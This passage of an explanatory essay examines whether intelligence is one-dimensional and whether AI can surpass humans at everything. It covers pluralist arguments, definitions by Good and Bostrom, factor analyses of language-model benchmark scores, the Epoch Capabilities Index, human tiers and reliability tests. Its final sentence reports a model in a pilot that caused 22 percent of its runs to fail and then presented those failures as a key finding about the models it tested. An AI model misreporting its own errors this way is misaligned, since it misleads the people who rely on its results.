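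Their other argument is that a system that spreads its energy over many tasks will do worse at any one of them than a system that concentrates on it. Kelly had likewise written in 2017 that a mind built to do everything can't match specialised ones. He also predicted that no single machine would outdo humans at everything they do, but this doesn't follow, because a machine can lose to every specialised machine and still surpass humans. Suppose that performance depends only on the resources a task gets, and that a person divides 12 units evenly among three tasks. A general machine divides 30 units evenly among the same tasks, and a specialised machine spends 30 on one of them. The specialised machine beats the general one at that task by 30 to 10, but the general machine beats the person at all three by 10 to 4.

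Kelly has better evidence in the history of physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any human, yet no single machine can beat an average person at everything she does. Software may be different, because one program can call on another. Nobody can combine a crane with a racing car and keep the advantages of both, but a program that chose the right specialist program for each task would have nearly all the specialists' strengths. Kelly himself expects engineers to combine many modes of thinking into "societies of mind".

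Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and to do useful things that humans can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. But a system may learn languages quickly and motor skills slowly, so speed of learning is also a profile rather than a single number, and someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

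### What pluralism costs

Oldenburg and colleagues contrast pluralists with "realists", who hold that intelligence is one universal process, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. Desert ants, for example, find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distances and directions they have travelled. This method would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist thinks that ants and humans solve one problem, planning a path, in different ways. A pluralist replies that "planning a path" is an observer's description, and that ants and humans face different problems because they are different creatures in different surroundings.

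Realists needn't believe in a complete ranking of minds. Oldenburg and colleagues note that there could be a best way to turn computing resources into performance even if different systems were best under different limits on those resources. Pluralists have a bigger difficulty, because if any way of thinking that suits its environment counts as intelligence, then nearly every species that has survived is intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues object that "a concept that applies to everything explains nothing". They suggest that under pluralism other properties would be more useful than intelligence, such as how dangerous an agent is to other agents.

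Such thorough pluralism would undermine Kelly's argument too. If we can judge each mind only in its own setting, we can't say that a squirrel remembers acorns better than a human would, or that a computer plays chess better than Carlsen. Kelly makes such comparisons throughout his essay, and so do Chilson and Schwitzgebel when they describe AI as superhuman in some domains. But once pluralists allow comparisons on each ability, it makes sense to ask whether one mind is ahead on all of them.

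### Better in every dimension

The computer scientist Ed Felten made this reply to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten had no settled view on whether intelligence has one dimension, but he thought "smarter than humans" had a meaning either way. His example was playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is much better than Felten at all of these, and so is better at playing centre field however the skills are weighted.

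*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodied the argument from many dimensions a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. The paper, dated 1 April, offers seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, since it might refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others. But we can say that cargo ships are larger than people without first choosing a measure of size.

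The parody shows that a comparison can be meaningful even when there are many measures. It gives no evidence that machines will surpass humans on every measure of intelligence. Size is also an unusually easy case, because its ordinary measures all rise together when an object is scaled up. Doubling every length of an object, for example, makes it twice as tall and gives it eight times the volume. Whether measures of intelligence also rise together when developers enlarge an AI system is an empirical question.

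A reader of Felten's post pointed out that we more or less know which skills make up centre field, but we know less about the components of intelligence. Without a complete list of abilities, the claim that a machine is better at everything can still be meaningful, but nobody could fully verify it. Kelly would add that nobody has yet discovered many of the abilities that matter.

### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

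Two well-known definitions of superhuman AI make more sense as claims about dominance than about position on a line. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition doesn't require anyone to rank people. Suppose A and B from the first table were the only two people alive. Neither dominates the other, but a machine with C's profile surpasses them both at everything. With billions of people, a machine has to beat the best human performance in each activity, a far higher standard than any one person meets.

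In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition needs no overall scale. "Greatly" requires gaps to have a size within each domain, but a gap in mathematics need not be comparable with a gap in vision. Some of his other descriptions do seem to need an overall scale, such as that of an AI system that reaches approximate parity with a human baseline and later matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity. A machine with very uneven abilities may never be at parity in any clear sense.

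Felten expects machines to surpass humans gradually, in more and more dimensions, so the date when they do so depends on how surpassing humans is defined. Suppose there are ten abilities and machines overtake people in one more of them every two years, starting in year 0. Machines are then better at something in year 0, at most things in year 10 and at everything in year 18. A Google DeepMind research statement defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". The machines in this example would meet that definition eight years before they dominated humans.

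### The trouble with "virtually all"

Dominance fails if there is a single exception. Suppose a machine is better than every human at every task except recognising a particular grandmother's handwriting, which her family does slightly better. The machine doesn't dominate her family, though almost everyone would call it superhuman. This is presumably why Bostrom wrote "virtually all" and added "of interest". But these words bring back the problem that dominance seemed to avoid, because someone has to decide how to count domains and which of them are interesting.

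The share of domains in which a machine leads depends on how finely we divide them. A machine that is ahead in 98 domains out of 100 seems to be ahead in virtually all of them. But suppose the other two are cooking and repairing houses, and someone divides each into 50 skills, with humans ahead in all of them. The machine now leads in 98 domains out of 198, fewer than half, though nobody's abilities have changed.

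Defenders of superintelligence can reply that exceptions matter only if they affect what a system can achieve. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* concedes that adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. But humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. At some point, perhaps a vague one, the things chimpanzees do better stopped mattering. A large enough lead also makes the exact weight given to each domain less important. If a machine leads by 50 points in nearly every domain and trails by 5 in the rest, and the points are comparable, humans come out ahead only if the exceptions get more than ten elevenths of the total weight.

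This is a good answer for anyone worried about what machines might do to us, but it changes the claim from "more intelligent than humans" to "able to do the things that give humans their power over other species". Pluralists can accept the second claim and say that it can be stated without the word "intelligence". The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar concession from the other side. According to Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, he allowed that intelligence might be a grab-bag of capabilities, as long as technology can keep improving some of the key ones.

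The pluralists' best reply is that a strange intelligence may fall short of humans on some tasks in every domain, even those where it seems to surpass them. A level of 9 in vision is already an average over many images. A classifier can label more pictures correctly than any person does and still fail on some that every person gets right. Dominance on "every ability" therefore presupposes a way to score each ability, and the dispute about Model X and Model Y can arise again over that scoring.

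Such weaknesses could also have practical effects. In a comment on the AGI Friday post, a reader predicted that even very skilled AI systems would keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and harm the systems themselves. The reader thought they could learn to avoid many of those situations, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room, but that a system attempting something really big would be bound to run into tasks it was very bad at. The reader still saw a danger to humanity, but expected it to look weirder than the usual picture of a machine that smoothly solves every problem. A weakness in one ability would hold back a large project less often if the system could get help with it from people or other machines.

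## Whether AI systems' test scores fall along one dimension

If pluralists are right, a machine's skill at one kind of task should be only weakly related to its skill at others. Researchers have checked this by treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. They have nearly always found a positive manifold, meaning that scores on different benchmarks correlate positively, as people's scores on different tests do. The correlations are usually stronger in models than in people. Researchers disagree about what produces the main dimension and how many others there are.

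### A general factor in language models

In an early study, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on some thirty tasks and found three dimensions, or factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average and that the three-factor model fitted poorly. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to their small sample.

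In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut the list to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. They scored these on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. Based on the standard classification of human abilities, they had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, but that statistical model failed. They got an acceptable fit with the general factor and one narrower factor for reading and knowledge.

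They called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement (what a model has learned from its training). Krakauer later overstated their conclusion, citing them as having settled on achievement.

Measurement noise in human scores explains part of the gap between 0.73 and the human figure. The AI scores contained very little noise because models don't get tired and the typical test had 300 questions. If human subtests have a reliability of 0.8, Spearman's correction for noise raises their average correlation to about 0.6, which is still lower than 0.73. The AI tests were also more alike than the parts of a human battery, since none of them involved pictures or spatial reasoning.

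Newer studies have found factors at least as strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers 83 models in six creative domains, including storytelling, one factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance. That factor remained after controlling for the models' skill at abstract reasoning, so it doesn't seem to be the same as that skill.

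*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 with twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. Only 96 configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons, had scores on all twelve. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79 percent of the variance, close to the 81 percent predicted by the formula given earlier.

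These studies are not fully independent, because some of them share a data source. Zhu and the neuropsychological study both used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kearns used the Open LLM Leaderboard, as did Ilić and Gignac.

### How many dimensions there are

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Parallel analysis, the strictest common rule, keeps a component only if it is larger than random data would produce. In Zhu's data, the first component accounted for as much variance as 9.5 average tests, and the second for as much as 0.9. Random data would often have produced more than 0.9, so the rule kept only the first component. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. One of their rules keeps any component that accounts for more variance than one average test. Used alone on 60 models and 44 unrelated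 benchmarks, that rule would keep more than a dozen components that were only noise.

Parallel analysis can also miss a weak but real dimension when the sample is small, so Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. The three factors' advantage was statistically clear with linear methods, which predicted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. The scores probably have some structure beyond one dimension, but it improves predictions only slightly over a single number.

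The formula used earlier for people implies that even if twelve abilities all correlated at 0.79, neither model would be better at all twelve in about 58 percent of pairs.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds its index on the assumption that one dimension is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

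score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)),

where *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*_b is a slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 33 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for GPT-5.

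The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, because old benchmarks are too easy for the new model and new benchmarks are too hard for the old one, but models released in between link the two sets of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores came closest to the actual ones.

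The equation accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent for those with more than 25. That is a good fit, but the same scores had helped to set the equation's numbers. A better test uses a measure from outside the benchmarks. The evaluation group METR estimates a "time horizon" for each AI model, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues related capability to the logarithm of the time horizon in about 60 percent of the models that had both figures, and checked the relation on the rest. It explained 85 percent of the variation, more than most single benchmarks did.

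The index has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index, which would make it an interval scale.

But the equal spacing comes from the choice of curve. If we replace every capability *C* with *A* = e^*C* and every difficulty *D* with *B* = e^*D*, the equation becomes

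score = *A*^*α* / (*A*^*α* + *B*^*α*),

which makes exactly the same predictions and ranks the models in the same order. On the original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which is steady growth. On the new one, their capability multiplied by about 1.7 every year, which is exponential growth. The benchmark scores can't tell us which is right. The data therefore support the index's ranking of models much better than they support any claim about the shape of its growth curve.

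Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. In their results, Claude models did better than their single scores predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. It now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with 160 overall, but less well elsewhere.

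The index also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the index, even though the questions and the models' answers stay the same.

### What Epoch AI found beyond one number

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to nearly the same data, keeping benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component had a positive weight on every benchmark listed and accounted for about half the variance, far less than the 79 percent in Zhu's data and close to the usual figure for people. The share was probably lower partly because the benchmarks were more varied, including video, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. The analysis also filled many gaps in the data with estimates from similar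 models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

A second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights to some vision and advanced mathematics benchmarks. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" and thought it reflected what Anthropic, which makes Claude, had chosen to work on.

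Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs. In its analysis of 15 benchmarks, the median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. People show a gap of similar size. The verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60, about a tenth higher than mental tests in general. So there is some evidence of narrower abilities in AI models, as in people, but the categories make less difference than a pluralist would expect. (Some of the pairs had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are very uncertain.)

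### What inflates the general factor

The people in a test sample are usually of similar age and belong to a species that changes very slowly, while the AI models in a sample may have been released years apart. Epoch AI points out that when models are separated by several years, the newer one will do better on almost any task, which raises every correlation between test scores.

Krakauer's data show how large this effect can be. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks. Release date alone explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each benchmark. If two benchmarks had nothing in common except that scores on both rise over time, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with release date, just as the correlation between two of Spearman's tests is the product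 of their loadings on *g*. For benchmarks at the two ends of Krakauer's range, that product is √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. If five benchmarks correlated at about 0.6 for this reason, their first component would account for 68 percent of the variance, even if no model was better than its contemporaries on more than one of them.

The actual first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, that share fell to 77 percent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. The time trend therefore makes the factor look stronger but doesn't fully explain it. Zhu made a similar adjustment but measured the first factor's share of only the variance that the benchmarks have in common, which fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. Because Zhu had only 96 configurations, the uncertainty range for this change was wide, from a fall of 33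 percentage points to a rise of 5.

Adjusting for release date can also remove too much. If models improved because developers found ways to raise one general ability, the time trend would partly reflect that ability, and subtracting the trend would hide it. The adjusted figures show only whether models released at the same time differ along one dimension.

Scores on different tests may also correlate because larger models, which have more adjustable numbers or "parameters", tend to do better on most tests. Kearns examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. In a standard factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance and was fairly closely correlated with size. Kearns then fitted his own statistical model, which treats size as an influence on ability and relates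 ability to scores by an S-curve. It gave three factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that size had created the illusion of a general factor.

Kearns's own comparisons count against that conclusion. He also fitted a statistical model with the S-curve but without size, and it split the variance into shares of 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the S-curve alone was enough to break up the factor. After he removed the effect of size, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 62 percent to 49 percent, which is still about as much as *g* accounts for in people. Someone who believes in a common cause could also question removing size, because if making an AI model larger improves everything it does, then size is a common cause or acts through one. Kearns would answer that size is a feature of a model's design and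 not an ability. That is true, but brain size is not an ability either, and psychologists count its correlation with *g* as evidence for *g*.

Differences in the amount and quality of training text may also produce correlations between AI systems' test scores. A model trained on more of the internet will probably score higher in both law and medicine. Krakauer suggests that shared training data may produce the correlations, because all the models learn from much the same internet text. But something that every model has in common can't explain the differences between them, just as whatever separates all humans from chimpanzees contributes nothing to *g*.

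Developers also know which benchmarks people watch, and a company that prepares its models for all of them will raise all the scores together. In most studies of human intelligence, few people practise for the tests. Finally, some benchmarks hardly differ. Ilić and Gignac's three tests of general knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were almost one test counted three times. A battery with many such tests will have a large first component whatever else it contains.

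### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as companies began to specialise. He grouped the models by release date and analysed each group separately, using four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
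| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last figure rests on only four models, so it provides almost no evidence of a decline. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60 percent of the variance on average, by chance alone. Krakauer acknowledges that he couldn't test this period statistically and calls the result descriptive.

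He puts more weight on the earlier fall, which also appears when he adds a fifth benchmark. But a correlation of 0.73 between two tests taken by seven models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.96. The correlations may also have fallen because the tests became too easy. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores differ less and errors in the questions start to determine their ranking, which lowers the correlations even if the models are as general as before. Zhu's larger sample from July 2026 still had one dominant component, which doesn't suggest the factor is disappearing.

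Krakauer also reports that progress on one ability comes at the expense of others, but his correlations are not evidence of such a trade-off. After he subtracted the general factor from the five core benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. The subtraction itself makes the average negative. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. For *n* benchmarks with equal remaining variance, the average correlation must then be −1/(*n* − 1). For five benchmarks that is −0.25, almost exactly Krakauer's figure.

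After the subtraction, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and scores in school mathematics and programming at 0.53. These correlations may reflect narrower abilities of the kind that Carroll found beneath *g*, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. They improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

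The scores can't show whether skills improve together because one helps another or because some companies spend more on all of them. Suppose that money spent on a skill improves only that skill, and that companies differ in their total budgets and in the few skills they favour with extra money. If budgets account for 80 percent of the variation in every skill and favourites account for the rest, all the skills correlate at 0.8. The first component of twelve benchmarks would then account for 82 percent of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found, even though no skill helps any other. Removing the time trend wouldn't rule out this explanation, because companies with different budgets release models in the same month.

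The deep world is Spearman's common-cause model without the skills specific to each test. The contingent world also has a common cause, the developer's budget, but it lies outside the AI system. Thomson's sampling model and mutualism fall between the two. In Thomson's model, programming and mathematics might draw on some of the same components, such as keeping track of variables, so better training data for one would partly improve the other. Under mutualism, learning to program would help an AI system learn mathematics faster or better.

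Experiments could distinguish these explanations, and they would be easier to run on AI models than on people. Nobody can make two identical copies of a child and teach only one of them to program. Researchers can copy a model exactly, train one copy on programming and give the other the same amount of ordinary text, and then test both on everything else. The explanations predict different results:

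| Explanation | Effect of training on programming alone |
|---|---|
| Deep | Every score rises, most of all on the tests with the highest loadings |
| Contingent | Only programming improves |
| Sampling | Scores rise on tests that use some of the same components |
| Mutualism | Other scores change little at first, but rise further in later training |

One such experiment wouldn't be enough, because programming might be an unusually useful skill. Repeating it with a different skill for each copy would give a table of how much training on each skill improves that skill and every other. In the contingent world, training would greatly improve only the skill being trained. Under sampling, blocks of related skills would improve together, and in the deep world the gains would spread across the whole table. To detect mutualism, the researchers would then have to resume ordinary training and see whether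 the copies drew further ahead.

Ilić and Gignac cite a 2023 experiment in which Anil and colleagues varied the number of parameters in PaLM 2, a Google language model, and tested the versions on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though not at the same rate on every test. This is better evidence of a common cause than a correlation across different companies' models, because the researchers changed the size themselves. But it doesn't show that size improves scores by raising a single ability. A larger model might have room for more separate skills, as the sampling account suggests.

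Epoch AI notes that the history of AI offers evidence for both views. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outperformed programs built for particular language tasks. Their success seems to fit the deep world, though the web contains examples of a vast number of tasks, so the models may have been learning many skills at once.

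Epoch AI sees the difference between Claude and other models as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which improving one skill doesn't necessarily improve the rest. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and long computer tasks, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies also spend large sums on training material for particular industries. This is stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to pay for each skill if improving one improved the rest. It isn't conclusive, because such training might improve many other skills and still be worth buying.

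Epoch AI proposes a cheaper test than retraining models: find a benchmark for something unusual that developers haven't prepared for, and check whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. A strong correlation would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the well-known unusual benchmarks may be a biased sample.

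The answer matters more for future progress than for ranking today's models. In the deep world, improving the one ability would also improve performance on tasks that nobody had trained for. In the contingent world, models could still become better at nearly everything, but developers would have to work on each skill separately, and progress would stay general only as long as they had the resources to work on every skill at once.

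## Whether humans and machines fit on the same scale

Even if a single number described AI models perfectly, it would not show how people compare with them. Comparing people with AI models, like comparing mice with humans, would require tests that both groups can take and reasons to think that a given score means the same thing in each.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call the second requirement measurement invariance. A question meets it if two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of answering correctly, whichever group they belong to. A reading passage about cricket fails if only one group grew up with the sport, because equally good readers from the other group will tend to score lower on it. A researcher can remove one bad passage, but if most of the questions have this problem, removing them leaves too few to compare the groups.

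Suppose a person and a machine each attempt many visual puzzles and many chemistry questions, with these rates of success:

| | Puzzles | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 25% |
| Machine | 25% | 90% |

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), without its slopes, gives the chance of success as σ(*C* − *D*), where *C* is ability and *D* is difficulty. A 90 percent chance means that ability exceeds difficulty by 2.2 units, and a 25 percent chance means that it falls short by 1.1. The person's scores therefore imply that chemistry is 3.3 units harder than the puzzles, while the machine's imply that it is 3.3 units easier, so no single set of difficulties fits both. The best compromise gives the two items the same difficulty and the two test-takers the same ability. It predicts 57.5 percent for all four scores and is off by 32.5 percentage points on each.

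Giving each item its own slope doesn't help much. Both curves still rise with ability, so the model predicts that the test-taker it places higher will do at least as well on both items. The model could match the chemistry scores exactly, but only by setting the puzzles' slope to zero, which means treating the puzzles as irrelevant to ability.

Each group might still have an excellent scale of its own, if cleverer people do better on both items and stronger machines do too. To join two such scales, researchers usually look for anchor items, which they assume are equally hard for both groups. Here, the person is 3.3 units ahead if the puzzles are the anchor, but the machine is 3.3 units ahead if chemistry is.

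Real scores show gaps almost this large. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, people with or working towards PhDs in other fields scored 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The best AI model scored 94.6 percent. On VPCT, a test of simple visual physics that many models have done poorly on, three volunteers got nearly everything right.

### Nine kinds of human on the index

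In a study published in September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added nine tiers of people to the ECI as if they were extra models. The tiers are average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts, a committee of each of these three groups, top performers, and two levels of high-school student.

To use a single dimension, the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including VPCT and the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a test-taker works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. People and machines fit on the resulting scale partly because it excludes the tests on which they differ most.

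The lab then kept all the benchmarks and gave each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. The expected score on a benchmark is

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*),

where *c* is the score from guessing, *d* is the difficulty and each *a* is the weight of one ability on that benchmark. Two abilities are enough for the example above. If puzzles depend only on the first and chemistry only on the second, both with a difficulty of zero and no guessing, the profiles (2.2, −1.1) for the person and (−1.1, 2.2) for the machine reproduce all four scores.

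Because the abilities' contributions are added together, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried multiplying the contributions, as Kovacs and Conway do in process overlap theory, but the calculation never converged. A mixture of adding and multiplying converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

The lab compared the versions by adding up the log probabilities each assigned to held-out scores. Four dimensions gave a total about 1,000 higher than one dimension did (standard error 33). Three dimensions achieved roughly four-fifths of that gain. Zhu had found that extra factors barely improved predictions, but used only models with scores on the same twelve benchmarks, while the lab's data covered about a hundred benchmarks and models going back to 2022. Only 52 of the lab's scores come from people, so much of the gain probably reflects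 differences among the models.

The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended most purely on them:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, research mathematics | Above all nine human tiers |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts |
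| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | Below people, but recent models haven't taken the tests |

The best models' profile and a human expert's are therefore incomparable, like those of A and B in the first table of imaginary systems. The lab estimated an 85 to 95 percent probability that models had passed each human tier on science, but doubted that this shows much about doing science. Every model since 2023 ranks above the human tiers on this ability. The chemistry tests reward broad recall, and even people with PhDs in chemistry scored only 43 percent on one of them. If a score reflects recall in a machine and reasoning in a chemist, invariance fails again, this time within a single ability.

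### How firmly the data place people

The scores fill only 6 percent of the lab's table, or about six scores per test-taker. With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and weights explain the data equally well, and at first different runs of the same calculation returned different abilities. The lab got the runs to agree by adding two assumptions. The first is that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. The second is that, on every ability, experts are at least as good as generalists and committees are at least as good as their members.

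Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers an average of 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence than the other six did, and they fitted the scores just as well. In those four runs, the best models are still worse than the average human at abstract puzzles, and are about to pass every human tier at agentic work. So we can't tell from this study whether machines have overtaken the average person at puzzles. The machines' lead on science is nearly the same in both groups of runs.

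The human scores come from unrelated studies with very different participants. On one mathematics benchmark, a single computer science student "who does not especially like mathematics" represents skilled generalists, and a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad represents domain experts. The top performers have two scores, one of them for guessing where photographs were taken. The domain experts have no score on the abstract puzzles, so their estimated fluid intelligence depends heavily on the assumption that they are no worse than generalists. That assumption seems reasonable on average, but it doesn't show how much better the experts are, which the lab needs to know to forecast when machines will catch up with them.

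The four-dimensional version also assumes invariance instead of testing it, because it uses the same weights and difficulty for each benchmark whether people or machines take it. To test invariance, researchers would need many people's answers to individual questions. They could then estimate the weights separately for people and machines and check whether they match.

### Right once and right every time

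A success rate can also hide how reliable a test-taker is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models, tested at Google, answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they succeeded on an average of 85.8 percent of families. The drop ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable of the 18 models to 80 points for the least reliable.

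Small error rates add up over repeated tries. Someone who is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent answers all right only 89 percent of the time, so most of the drop for the best models is what we would expect from their single-try scores. People miscount mugs too, and even when most people can answer a question, they don't all get it right every time.

The exam's questions are also deliberately unrepresentative. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, and only if people could answer it by common sense and would find the failure absurd. The results show that such questions exist but not how common they are. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

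The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is at the other extreme. Human mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires it to surpass the best human in every activity, and this proof is strong evidence that a machine can do so in one of them. Claude did not work entirely alone, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

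A model can prove a famous theorem and miscount mugs partly because it only has to find a proof once. The proof checker Lean rejects bad proofs quickly and cheaply, so a system can fail a thousand times and still prove the theorem. When checking is slow or expensive, each failure wastes time or money, so reliability matters more. A level of 9 for mathematics in an ability profile could describe a system's best result or its usual one, and a machine might be ahead of people on its best result but behind on its usual one.

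### Scores with a human standard at the top

Epoch AI has tested reliability in a more practical way, by giving models its own staff's work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. A score of 100 percent means it would be fine to automate the task. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 percent. Epoch would still have had to reject or revise all the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

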